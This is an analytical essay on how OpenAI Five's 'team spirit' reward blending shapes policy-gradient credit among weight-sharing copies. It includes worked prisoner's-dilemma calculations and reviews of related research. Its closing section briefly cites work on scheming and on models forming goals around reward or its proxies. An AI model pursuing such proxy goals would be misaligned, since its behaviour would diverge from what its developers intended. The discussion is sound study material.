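When one set of weights plays every hero on a team and each copy receives only its own reward, the usual policy-gradient update trains the network to raise the reward of whichever copy is acting, even if the other copies lose more than that copy gains. Because the copies share weights, each update changes how all of them play. They can all end up earning less as a result, and training does not necessarily reverse the change.

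### Two ways to credit the same action

Suppose n copies each take one action. Copy i observes oᵢ, takes action aᵢ and collects a return Gᵢ from its raw rewards. The expression ∇log π(aᵢ|oᵢ) stands for the change in the weights that would make aᵢ more probable after oᵢ. The usual update has one term for each copy and averages over many games:

individual update = average of Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ|oᵢ) × Gᵢ

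Each copy's action is multiplied only by that copy's own return. Terry and colleagues likewise describe the agents as learning independently under parameter sharing.

The gradient of the copies' total return is a different quantity. It gives the direction in which a small change to the weights, made in every copy at once, raises the total fastest. Because the copies draw their actions independently, the probability of a whole set of actions is the product of the copies' separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the gradient multiplies the sum by everything the copies earned:

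total gradient = average of Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ|oᵢ) × (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ)

The extra terms credit each action with its effect on the other copies.

Suppose copy A takes an action that raises its own score by 1 point and lowers copy B's by 3. The individual update multiplies A's action by 1, making it more probable. B's loss also enters the update, but it multiplies whatever B did. Since B's action did not cause the loss, this penalty falls on all of B's possible actions alike and averages out over many games. Sharing weights doesn't correct this, because no term multiplies A's action by B's loss. The total gradient, by contrast, multiplies A's action by 1 − 3 = −2, making it less probable.

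Team spirit supplies the missing connection. If τ stays fixed during a game, copy i's blended return is (1 − τ) × Gᵢ plus τ/n times the total. Putting this in place of Gᵢ and separating the two parts gives:

blended update = (1 − τ) × individual update + (τ/n) × total gradient

At τ = 0, only the individual update remains. At τ = 1, the update is the total gradient divided by n, which is the gradient of the team's average return. In the example, A's blended return is 1 − 2τ, so training discourages the action only when τ is above 0.5.

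We derived this decomposition ourselves from the published mixing formula. It also holds for long games, where each action has its own term and the return counts only the rewards that come after that action.

### What changes in a real training run

The decomposition is exact for an average update calculated from actual returns. OpenAI Five used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of games can change the policy, and a critic that predicted returns. PPO and the critic each make the decomposition approximate.

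Subtracting the critic's prediction from the return reduces noise without changing the average update, because the prediction does not depend on which action the copy then draws. But OpenAI Five also used the critic in place of distant rewards. With each step of delay, a reward's direct weight in the advantage estimate shrank to 95% of its previous value. By our calculation, a reward that arrives ten seconds after an action has a direct weight of about 2%. The rest of its influence has to come through the critic, which must predict a higher return soon after the action.

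This matters for generosity because generous actions often take time to benefit the team. A support that leaves gold for the carry may help the team several minutes later. Even at τ = 1, the support's action gets most of its credit only if the critic has learned that a richer carry makes future reward more likely. If the critic underestimates this effect, the update gives a teammate's gain less weight than it has in the formula.

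PPO compares an action's current probability with its probability when the copy took it. At the setting Berner and colleagues report, an action stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. The sign of the blended advantage determines which limit applies, so clipping the blend is not the same as blending two clipped updates.

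Some of the data also came from slightly older weights, because the weights changed during the one to two minutes it took to play part of a game with a new version of the network and send the record to the machines that calculated updates. Berner and colleagues found that adding more delay slowed learning, sometimes severely. The optimiser also rescaled the change to each weight separately, which can alter the direction of the overall update.

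None of these approximations gives a copy's action credit for a teammate's solo reward when τ = 0. A copy could still learn to pass on information that raised only a teammate's reward if training adjusted the weights through the cross-hero pool, as is usual for layers of this kind. This would not be a sacrifice, because passing on the information did not lower the copy's own reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma between two copies

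A small game makes the effect of τ easier to calculate. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate. With typical payoffs, a player receives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

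Suppose two copies of one network play this game once. They receive identical inputs, so both cooperate with the same probability p, but their actions are sampled independently. The calculations below are our own.

A copy that cooperates earns 3p on average. A copy that defects earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Cooperating therefore earns 1 + p less than defecting, so the individual update lowers p whatever its starting value. Both copies learn to defect and end with 1 point each.

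The average return of the two copies is 1 + 3p − p². Its slope is 3 − 2p, which is positive for every p from 0 to 1. An update that followed this gradient would raise p until the copies always cooperated and earned 3 each. Team spirit does not change this slope, because it leaves the average return unchanged.

With blended reward, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is:

(1 − τ) × (−1 − p) + (τ/2) × (3 − 2p) = 2.5τ − 1 − p

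When this is positive, training raises p, and when it is negative, training lowers p. The copies settle as follows:

| Team spirit (τ) | Probability of cooperating | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 2.69 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 1 | 3.00 |

The two thresholds come from the switching ratio for a pair of copies. By cooperating with a partner that defects, a copy gives up 1 point and the partner gains 4, and the switching ratio equals 4 at τ = 0.4. By cooperating with a partner that cooperates, a copy gives up 2 points and the partner gains 3, a ratio of 1.5, which corresponds to τ = 0.8. Between these thresholds, a copy does better by cooperating with a defector and defecting against a cooperator, so copies that must behave alike end up mixing cooperation and defection.

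If the network can tell the copies apart, the middle of the table changes. When each copy receives a tag and τ is 0.5, a small difference between the copies' probabilities of cooperating tends to grow, because the less one copy cooperates, the more the other gains by cooperating. Training would eventually make one copy always cooperate and the other always defect. The cooperator earns no raw reward, but its blended reward is 1.25, compared with 1 if it also defected. The average return is 2.5, compared with 1.69 for untagged copies. An observer might think that only the cooperator cared about its partner, although both copies have the same weights and the same τ.

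These results depend on each copy drawing its action at random separately. If one draw decided both actions, the copies would either both cooperate and earn 3 each or both defect and earn 1 each, so the individual update would favour cooperation even at τ = 0. With separate draws, one copy sometimes defects while the other cooperates, and the defector's 5 points push the update towards defection.

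In a single round, agents also can't respond to each other's choices. OpenAI Five's copies had memories and took thousands of actions in each game, so one copy could in principle learn to help only teammates that had helped it. Cooperating might then raise a copy's own reward, even if it were rewarded only individually. The dilemma shows that shared weights don't produce cooperation by themselves, but it doesn't show that individual reward always prevents it.

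### Published results on identical players

Philosophers and decision theorists have long discussed what someone should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, mentions the idea of treating exact copies as fully under one's "logical control". An agent that accepted this would compare 3 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. The individual update instead compares a copy's two actions while holding the partner's probability of cooperating fixed.

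*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learning when the environment responds to the agent's policy as well as to its actions, as happens when a partner always runs the agent's current policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner, which estimates what each action is worth and chooses accordingly, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy.

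In the two-copy dilemma with individual reward, always cooperating is not ratifiable, because if both copies have that policy, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, since defecting is better at every p. Bell and colleagues also show that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting but that learning sometimes cannot converge to it. Their theorem does not directly apply to OpenAI Five, which used a policy-gradient method, but that method leads to the same policy in this game.

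The closest published result to our decomposition concerns full pooling. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) considers players who all receive the same payoff and have interchangeable roles. It proves that if the players share a strategy that they cannot improve by all making the same small change, then no single player can raise the payoff by changing its own strategy, even by a large amount.

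The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could improve the payoff by switching to some action, and let every player switch to that action with a tiny probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, two players will almost never switch in the same game, so nearly all of the effect comes from games in which one player switches alone. Switching alone improves the payoff on average, so the small shared change does too, which contradicts the premise that no such change could.

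With full pooling, a shared network that reaches such an optimum has therefore also found the best action for each copy, given how the others play. Emmons and colleagues extend the result to several competing teams, each with its own common payoff, as in Dota 2 at τ = 1. The players must be interchangeable, but they can have heroes with different abilities if each player is equally likely to get any hero. The proof also requires that the strategy can move a little probability onto any action. A network of limited size may be unable to do this in one situation without changing its behaviour in others.

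The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared strategy is the best available. In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving taxis earn 2 if one goes to the residential area and the other to the business area, and 1 if both go to the same place. Taxis that cannot be told apart do best by each tossing a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither can improve on this alone, because the other is still equally likely to go either way. If both change at once and choose different destinations, they earn 2.

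Such cases may be common. Emmons and colleagues generated games with random payoffs for two to five players and searched for the best strategy that all the players could share. In 36% to 60% of the games, depending on their size, that strategy required players to choose randomly among actions. In games that require this, two players could do better together by making different small changes to the shared strategy.

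Emmons and colleagues left the prisoner's dilemma out of their experiments because giving both players the same payoff would destroy its essential structure. Pooling has the same effect on the two-copy game. At τ = 1, each copy earns 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so neither copy gains by defecting.

They also prove a weaker result for nearly equal payoffs. If each player's payoff is within ε of the common one, no player can gain more than 2ε by leaving the shared optimum. In the dilemma at τ = 0.7, ε is 0.75, so the bound is 1.5. The actual gain from defecting against a partner that always cooperates is only 0.25, but that is enough for training to move the copies away from full cooperation.

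Researchers who study very large populations similarly distinguish mean-field games from mean-field control. The solution to a mean-field game is a policy that no individual can gain by abandoning, while the solution to a mean-field control problem is the policy that gives the population the highest average return. If a large population plays our dilemma in random pairs, the first solution is to defect and the second is to cooperate.

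### Self-play between teams with the same weights

In most of OpenAI Five's training games, all ten heroes used the same network weights, and their rewards summed to zero. Their total return was therefore zero for any weights, so its gradient was also zero.

If training had credited each action with the combined reward of all ten copies, every action in these games would have received zero credit, and the network could not have learned to collect gold, kill an enemy or destroy a tower from rewards. It learned because the software calculated a separate reward for each copy and credited that copy's actions with it. This argument is ours, but it uses only the reward rule and training setup that Berner and colleagues describe.

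When one team destroys a tower, the update makes the attackers' recent actions more probable in their situation and the defenders' actions less probable in theirs. Both teams use the same weights, but their observations differ, so one update can improve both attack and defence.

Pooling at τ = 1 changes this only within each team. The five copies on one side all receive the same reward, and the five on the other side receive its negative. With the opposing team's policy held fixed, each team's update follows the gradient of that team's average return.

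In games against older versions of the network, only five heroes ran the current weights, and their total reward was not fixed at zero. Following the gradient of that total could have trained the network to beat its older opponents. But giving all five copies the same credit would have meant full pooling, which OpenAI did not use at the start of training.

### Scoring the weights as a whole

Some training methods don't assign credit to individual actions. An evolution strategy, for example, makes many slightly altered versions of a network, lets each version play, and moves the weights towards the versions that scored best. If every copy on a team runs the same altered weights and the score is the team's total return, the search favours weights that earn the most for the copies together.

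In the two-copy dilemma, such a search would find cooperation without any team spirit. A version that cooperates with probability 0.6 earns 2.44 on average, against 2.25 for one that cooperates with probability 0.5, so the more cooperative version wins. Changing τ makes no difference, since it doesn't change the total. But the result depends on giving the altered weights to both copies. If only one copy ran them and the score was its own return, the less cooperative version would win.

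Berner and colleagues considered evolution strategies and several other methods early in the project, and PPO was the first to show progress. One difficulty with evolution strategies is that a single score doesn't show which of the roughly 100,000 actions five heroes take in a 45-minute game helped. Self-play would also need a different arrangement, because the rewards of ten copies of the same altered network would always sum to zero.

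Scoring a whole network by the games it wins can nevertheless reveal improvements that a policy-gradient method misses. While investigating a bug, a member of the OpenAI team set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero. The altered network won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it barely changed the network's shaped reward, the sum of all the items OpenAI rewarded.

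In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009) tested how selection works on teams of simulated robots. Each robot had a small neural network, and a string of bits called its genome set the network's weights. Teams of ten searched an arena for tokens and pushed them to one wall. In some teams all ten robots had the same genome, and in others the genomes differed.

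The researchers combined each kind of team with two ways of choosing parents for the next generation. Under individual selection, a robot's chance of being a parent was proportional to its own score, while under team selection, a team's chance was proportional to its total score. Each population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations, and the researchers repeated every combination 20 times.

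A robot could move a small token alone and received 1 point for it. Moving a large token took at least two robots, and each of the ten team members then received 1 point whether or not it had helped. In the arena with both kinds of token, a robot could collect only small ones and still receive points for the large ones its teammates moved.

Among teams of identical robots, individual and team selection led to similar performance. The table gives P, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of selection had no effect:

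| Tokens in the arena | P, selection in proportion to score | P, selection of the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Six small | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| Four large | 0.839 | 0.903 |
| Six small and four large | 0.310 | 0.394 |

The two kinds of selection are mathematically equivalent when selection is proportional to score, although high P values alone would not prove equivalence. A genome carried by ten identical robots has ten chances of selection, and their sum is proportional to the team's total score. A robot that exploits its teammates gives its genome no advantage, because the exploited robots carry the same genome.

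Waibel and colleagues point out that other selection rules could break this equivalence, although they found no difference when they selected the top 30%. In our dilemma, for example, pairs that always cooperate earn 3 each, while pairs that cooperate half the time average 2.25 but sometimes include a player who earns 5. Selecting only the highest-scoring individuals would favour the second policy, even though its copies earn less on average.

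Individual selection changed which tokens teams with mixed genomes collected. In the arena with both kinds of token, these teams collected most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. The other three combinations of team type and selection collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Mixed teams scored about the same under either kind of selection (P = 0.490), so this difference in behaviour would not have been visible from the score alone.

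Identical teams also scored higher than mixed teams in that arena, but this could have had causes other than common interest. Each robot in an identical team had to coordinate with only one kind of teammate, and team selection among mixed robots could reward a poor genome for being in a good team. Waibel and colleagues ran further tests in which both kinds of team tried equal numbers of genomes and only the robots that moved a large token got points for it, and the identical teams still did better.

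The experiment used evolution rather than policy gradients, and the two methods would assign credit for a large token differently even in a team of identical robots. With individual reward, a policy-gradient update would credit a robot that helped move the token with only its own 1 point, the same as for a small token. Individual selection in proportion to score credits the genome with all 10 points, because every robot that receives a point carries that genome.

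## Why OpenAI Five began with individual reward

Full pooling (τ = 1) gives training the right objective, because the average update then follows the gradient of the team's average return. Berner and colleagues write that this is what they ultimately wanted to optimise. They began with most of the weight on each hero's own reward because a pooled reward also credits each hero with what the other four did. This adds noise to each batch, although it averages out over enough games.

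### How a teammate's luck gets into the update

Suppose a hero makes a last hit worth 0.4 just as a teammate across the map dies and loses 1, while the other three heroes earn nothing. With separate rewards, the hero receives 0.4, and the update makes the last hit more probable. With pooled reward, it receives (0.4 − 1)/5 = −0.12. If the critic had predicted a reward of about zero, the update makes the last hit less probable, although the hero played well. Pooled reward can also give a hero that achieves nothing credit for a teammate's kill.

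*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares two estimates of an agent's policy gradient, one using the value of the whole team's joint action and the other using only the value of the agent's own action. The first has extra variance, which grows in proportion to the number of agents and with the square of how much a single agent's action can change the result. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) simplifies this to an approximate rule that, with N agents, the variance is the noise from an agent's own exploration plus N − 1 times the noise from each other agent. The batch therefore has to grow with the number of agents to keep the error constant.

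Team spirit lets a designer choose how much of this noise to accept. In our own example calculation, a hero can take either of two positions in a fight. The better position raises one team member's raw reward by 0.2 on average, and luck makes each hero's raw reward vary from fight to fight with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how many times the hero must try each position before the expected difference in its blended reward is twice the standard error.

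| Team spirit (τ) | Position helps the hero itself | The same, if all five heroes share the same luck | Position helps one teammate instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | never detectable |
| 0.3 | 205 | 346 | 32,900 |
| 0.5 | 222 | 556 | 8,000 |
| 0.8 | 358 | 1,543 | 1,800 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The first and last columns assume that the heroes' luck is independent, but in Dota 2 it often isn't, since winning a team fight can bring gold to several heroes at once. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise explains that in PPO with a common objective, the variance of one agent's gradient depends on the variance of each agent's advantage and the covariance between every pair of agents' advantages. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward, which adds more noise. With independent luck, this raises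 the first column from 200 to 240 at τ = 0 and from 1,000 to 2,000 at τ = 1.

A network that starts from random weights must learn many skills of the kind in the first column, such as how to land a last hit or aim a spell. Berner and colleagues say they started with a low τ because it reduces the variance of the gradient, so each hero gets a clearer reward for learning to fight. Later, more of the remaining skills are of the kind in the last column, which a low τ makes much harder to learn.

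Teammates may also add less noise to one another's updates as they improve. Early in training, they act almost at random and their mistakes do a lot of harm, so the result of Kuba and colleagues implies the most extra variance then. That variance should fall as the team settles on sensible actions, although Berner and colleagues don't report measuring this.

### How the need for data grows with the team

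Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that any algorithm that learns only from a team's total reward can need more trials as the team grows. In their example, n agents each choose once between an action that earns the agent 1 and an action that earns 0, and the learner sees only the average reward over all the agents. To get close to the best policy in every such game, the learner needs at least (0.32n − 1.39)/log(n + 1) trials, which is roughly linear in n. The formula gives 46 trials for 1,000 agents and about 2,800 for 100,000.

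The proof is a counting argument. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and a learner without randomness can end up with at most that many policies. But there are 2ⁿ equally likely sets of right actions, so if m is too small, some games have no good policy among those the learner could reach. Bagnell and Ng then extend the argument to learners that use randomness.

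If each agent sees its own reward, it only has to try both actions once, however many other agents there are. Bagnell and Ng prove that for a wider class of games, in which each agent directly affects a limited number of neighbours and the agents explore enough, the number of trials needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of agents.

These results do not apply directly to OpenAI Five. For five agents, the lower bound is about 0.1 trials, which is no constraint. The logarithmic result also assumes a learner that uses the separate rewards to build a model of the game and then picks the policy with the highest total reward. At a low τ, OpenAI Five instead trained each copy mainly to raise its own reward, which does not guarantee the best result for the team.

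In an experiment closer to OpenAI's method, Bagnell and Ng trained agents with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Each agent decided when to reboot its machine in a simulated ring of computers, where a machine was more likely to fail if its neighbour had failed. With the global reward, the number of samples needed rose roughly in line with the number of agents. With local rewards, it stayed about the same up to more than 100 agents. Bagnell and Ng warn that local rewards are not guaranteed to lead to the cooperative optimum.

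That risk appeared in level-based foraging, the game in which agents combine their levels to collect food. In *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, Le and Ta (2026) trained agents in two scenarios of the game with the same algorithm. Training on global reward converged in both. Training on local reward can be faster, particularly with many agents, but it led to a worse policy where the task required cooperation. Le and Ta's method keeps the rewards separate and credits an action with another agent's reward only from the point when the action could have affected that agent. In the last-hit example, this would remove the distant teammate's death from the hero's update while still letting the hero learn to rescue a teammate beside it. Team spirit is much cruder, because it gives all four teammates the same weight wherever they are.

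### What OpenAI set τ to

OpenAI gave different figures for its schedule at different times. The switching ratios here come from the mixing formula.

| Account | τ at the start | τ at the end | Switching ratio, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of June 2018 | 0 | 1 | none to 1 |
| OpenAI's 2018 note on its reward | 0.2 | 0.97 | 21 to 1.15 |
| Final paper, OpenAI Five | 0.3 | 1.0 | 12.7 to 1 |
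| Final paper, Rerun | 0.3 | 0.8 | 12.7 to 2.25 |

OpenAI was probably simplifying when it wrote in the announcement that it moved team spirit from 0 to 1 over training, since it had first explained that the value ranges from 0 to 1. Some of the differences from the more detailed accounts may also reflect different runs, because the post describes the system on 6 June 2018 and the run that produced the final OpenAI Five began on 30 June. None of the more detailed accounts begins at zero, so "individual reward" at the start means a mixture weighted heavily towards each hero's own reward.

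Berner and colleagues don't say when τ reached 1, but they report that it was already 1 when OpenAI added an item called Divine Rapier to the game on 28 November 2018. The network therefore trained with fully pooled reward for at least the last four and a half of its ten months, including the period before it beat OG.

Rerun was a second network that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 with the final version of the game and code. Its τ stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun reached the earlier system's skill first. Rerun later won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and used about a fifth as much computation.

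Rerun, the strongest network that Berner and colleagues describe, never received fully pooled reward, so full pooling wasn't necessary to reach OpenAI Five's level of play. This doesn't show that τ = 0.8 is better than τ = 1, because Rerun also avoided ten months of changes to the game and the network, and nobody trained a second Rerun at τ = 1.

### The experiment on team spirit

Berner and colleagues ran one direct comparison of different values of τ. They trained networks for about a week on batches one-eighth the size of Rerun's and tracked each network's TrueSkill, a rating based on wins and losses against a fixed pool of other networks. A network that acts at random scores 0, OpenAI's hand-written bot scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scored 254. A lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games.

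OpenAI counted how many network updates each value of τ needed to reach a given rating and compared the count with a baseline at τ = 0.3. Below a rating of 125, τ = 0 (purely individual reward) was fastest. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was fastest at ratings of 150 and 175.

This is the pattern we would expect from the variance argument, but the evidence is limited. Berner and colleagues could not repeat every experiment, and four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points. The comparison also ends well before the agents reach expert play. They "hypothesize" that τ = 1.0 will be best later in training, since it optimises the reward they care about. They did not test this, and the experiment did not compare a rising τ with a constant one.

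The small batches may also have made high values of τ look worse than they would in the main run. Averaging over more data reduces noise, and OpenAI Five's largest batches were about 25 times the size of those in the experiment. If pooling rewards hurts early training because of noise, a run with larger batches could start pooling sooner.

A network can learn without any individual reward. In a related experiment, Berner and colleagues trained one only on winning or losing, which is a team reward. It reached a rating of 155 and consistently beat the hand-written bot, but it needed far more data than the baseline. After watching its games, they judged that it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game.

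### A network that could observe its own team spirit

When OpenAI first introduced team spirit, it tried drawing τ at random from four values for each training game. The network received 128 learned numbers indicating which value applied. The developers hoped that mixing very selfish and very selfless games would lead the network to explore different styles of play. They soon decided this was not helping and stopped.

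OpenAI's tools for modifying a network during training could not easily remove parts of it, so the developers left the input in place and fixed it to one of its four entries. That entry held the 128 parameters that a team member set to zero, which raised the win rate to about 55%. The entry had been the same in every game since the trial ended, so it no longer carried any information about τ and acted as a constant added inside the network. The higher win rate is therefore not evidence that the network played better because a signal to share was removed. Berner and colleagues also tried changing the 128 parameters in random directions, which always made the network worse, and they don't know why zero was special.

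We might have learned more about the heroes' behavior from the abandoned trial than from anything else OpenAI did with τ. If the network had learned to use τ as an input, the developers could have changed it from the most selfish value to the most selfless and compared how the heroes played with the same weights. Berner and colleagues do not report how the heroes behaved in the trial's games.

### The Divine Rapier

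A hero that dies keeps most of its items but drops the Divine Rapier, a valuable weapon that an ally or an enemy can then pick up. OpenAI Five learned to play with the Rapier available, but as Rerun's heroes began to use it, both their reward and their TrueSkill fell. When the developers repeated the experiment without the item, TrueSkill kept rising.

Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit (τ) explains the difference between OpenAI Five and Rerun. OpenAI Five began training with the Rapier when τ was already 1, while Rerun trained with it from the start. An item that can pass from one player to another may make the reward vary so much that the critic cannot learn to predict it.

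If the developers are right, pooling reduced noise in this case. When a hero dies and an ally picks up the Rapier, one hero's prospects fall and another's rise. At τ = 1 these changes largely cancel in the team's average, while at τ = 0.3 each hero's reward still depends heavily on who ends up with the weapon. The variance argument assumes that teammates' luck is independent or moves together, but here it moves in opposite directions. However, OpenAI Five was also much more experienced when the item was introduced, and the developers don't report trying the Rapier in Rerun at a higher τ.

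### What the developers saw

The most direct account of the shift from selfishness to cooperation is a news article, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018). Gershgorn reported that the heroes at first learned to steal kills from one another, and began to work together as OpenAI raised team spirit. Brooke Chan, an engineer on the project, told him, "They start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

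The mixing formula makes the first part of this plausible. Suppose a hero takes a kill that a teammate was about to make, and the kill is worth k in raw reward to whoever gets it. The hero gains k and the teammate misses out on k, so the hero's blended reward rises by (1 − τ) × k. That is 80% of the kill's value at τ = 0.2 and 3% at τ = 0.97. Some incentive to steal remains at any τ below 1, but near the end of the schedule almost any other consideration would outweigh it, such as a better target nearby or a teammate who could use the gold better.

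The developers had watched many games, so their description deserves some weight. But neither the article nor Berner and colleagues' paper reports how often heroes stole kills or rescued teammates, and other things changed along with τ. The heroes became far more skilled over the same period, and rescuing a teammate takes skill. OpenAI also made the network give more weight to distant rewards. Since a rescued teammate may later help to destroy a tower, which rewards the rescuer at any τ, this change could produce more rescues even if the heroes shared their solo rewards as before. OpenAI's announcement nevertheless stated that team spirit controls teamwork.

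Heroes can stay close together simply because each of them earns more that way, and some of the play that looked most like team spirit appeared early in training, when τ would have been at its lowest. Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five favoured large group fights in this period, at the expense of collecting resources. At one stage, all five heroes preferred to stay in a single lane and fight whoever came. The developers regarded this as a bad habit because it brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes.

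Berner and colleagues say the system's style of play is difficult to analyse rigorously, and they describe it only in broad terms. Their experiment with τ measured how fast networks learned to win, and they published only the ratings. It could also have provided evidence about how τ affects behaviour, since it produced networks that reached the same rating with different values of τ. Counting how often each network took a teammate's kill, or used mana to heal an ally, would have separated the effect of the reward from the effect of skill, at least up to a rating of 175.

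## What allegiance among copies could mean, and how to test for it

Counting rescues and stolen kills would show how a change in team spirit alters the heroes' play, but not whose reward the heroes are trying to raise. Under fully pooled reward, a support in OpenAI Five's training games that healed a carry could raise its own reward, its team's total and another copy's reward with the same spell.

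### Four descriptions of one heal

Suppose a network trained at τ = 1 is playing the support and spends mana on a badly hurt teammate. Each of these descriptions fits:

- The policy favours the reward stream credited to the copy that is acting. At τ = 1, healing raises that stream if the teammate gains more than the heal costs.
- The policy favours its team, meaning the heroes on its side, whoever controls them.
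- The policy favours heroes that run on the same weights, whichever side they are on.
- The policy favours nobody in general. Training made healing more probable in situations like this one, and the network has learned a great many such habits.

Changing the situation can distinguish these possibilities. If a human takes over the hurt hero, a policy that favours its own weights no longer has a reason to heal it, while a policy that favours its team still does. If the developers return to individual reward and the network can detect this, a policy that favours its own stream keeps its mana. A policy that consists of habits acts as before wherever the situation resembles training, but could do almost anything elsewhere. One network could also combine these, for example by favouring its team in large fights and following habits in the lanes.

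### What a selfish copy wants

A copy could favour its own stream even though all the copies have the same weights and the weights don't single out any one copy. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) explains this with the example of two nationalists. Both believe "my country right or wrong", but they want different things because "my" refers to a different country for each. Identical copies can likewise share the rule "everything to me!" and disagree about who should get the gold. In OpenAI Five, a copy could use the hero embedding to identify which hero was "me".

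Armstrong discusses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss decides whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. He says it isn't obvious that the Monday copy would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three. The offer has a gain-to-cost ratio of 3, so under the team-spirit formula, a pair of copies should accept it when τ is above 0.5.

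He also describes a "copy-altruistic" agent, who doesn't mind whether she or another Sleeping Beauty gets a chocolate bar but would rather Cinderella didn't get it. Her preferences match the description in which a policy favours its own weights.

Another of Armstrong's examples shows how easily a test can miss these differences. The coin now decides whether an experimenter creates one copy or two, and each copy may buy a coupon that pays £1 if there are two. An altruist who adds up the copies' winnings will pay up to £2/3, because both copies collect when the coupon pays out, while one who averages them will pay up to £1/2.

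The most a selfish copy will pay for a coupon depends on what it counts as itself. If it cares only about its own body, it will pay up to £2/3, like the altruist who adds. If it also cares about whichever identical person would exist in the one-copy case, it will pay up to £1/2, like the altruist who averages. So we can't tell from the price whether a copy is selfish, because buying a coupon never takes anything from the other copy. A test of allegiance needs a choice that sets one copy's interest against the other's, as the chocolate offer does.

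Wei Dai, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, lists three ways to build a selfish agent. The agent's goal can depend on what it perceives. The goal can instead contain a detailed description of one individual, fixed when the agent is created. Or the agent can begin by caring about everyone and, after each observation, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. A network trained on separate streams fits the second design badly, because the same weights have to serve whichever hero a copy plays. A commenter on Dai's essay suggests that a goal can point at its owner, as a file offset points to different data when someone moves it to another computer.

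Dai considers the first and last designs unstable, because such agents would want to change their own values. In an example from the discussion under the essay, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist could turn out to be either copy, so it prefers the generous choice. Afterwards, the copy that chooses takes the 1 unit. The egoist would therefore want to change its values before it is copied. Armstrong also doubts that selfishness is "a stable concept", since agents that can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so.

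The egoist's two points of view correspond to the two ways of crediting an action under parameter sharing. The individual update trains each copy to take the 1 unit, while the gradient of the total return trains both to give the 2 units. For a pair, the blended reward favours giving once τ is above 2/3. OpenAI Five's copies could not change their own reward, but the developers changed it by raising τ.

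### From pooled reward to valuing the team

When OpenAI introduced team spirit in 2018, it described the coefficient as setting how much each hero "should care about" its own reward and the team's average. Brooke Chan's remark to Gershgorn that the heroes "start caring more" about one another goes a step further, from what training rewarded to what the heroes value. An argument for that step needs four premises:

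1. The reward in training stated what was good for the team.
2. Training produced a policy that earns a lot of that reward.
3. A policy that earns a lot of a reward has a goal that guides its choices.
4. The goal is the thing the reward measured, and not something else that accompanied it in training.

If all four are true, the policy values the team.

The team average that every copy receives at τ = 1 includes rewards for much more than winning. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes many recorded cases in which hand-written reward functions reward means as well as ends, which can speed up learning but also lead to unintended behaviour. OpenAI's list rewards gold, experience and health, which are useful mainly because they help a team win. Before the reduction for game time, winning adds as much to each hero's pooled reward as about 4,170 gold earned anywhere on the team.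 A policy whose goal was exactly this reward would act to increase its teammates' gold even when the gold could no longer affect the result.

The match record supports the premise that training succeeded, but a policy can earn a high total reward without learning every behaviour the reward favours. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on training language models, describes a model rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting. If the problems are too hard, the model learns the format perfectly while its accuracy stays near zero, because it can earn only the format reward. Similarly, a Dota network trained at τ = 1 could earn most of its reward from gold and towers and never discover a rare kind of sacrifice that would also increase its reward.

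The premise that a successful policy has a goal is more controversial. Nothing in a policy-gradient update requires the network to represent the reward or aim at it. *Scheming AIs* (2023), citing Turner and Ringer, accepts that even goal-directed models trained by reinforcement learning need not have reward as their goal. But it argues that if training favours highly rewarded actions, it is natural to expect goals "in the vicinity of" reward. Such a goal would help in situations that no existing habit covers, and a long game of Dota has many.

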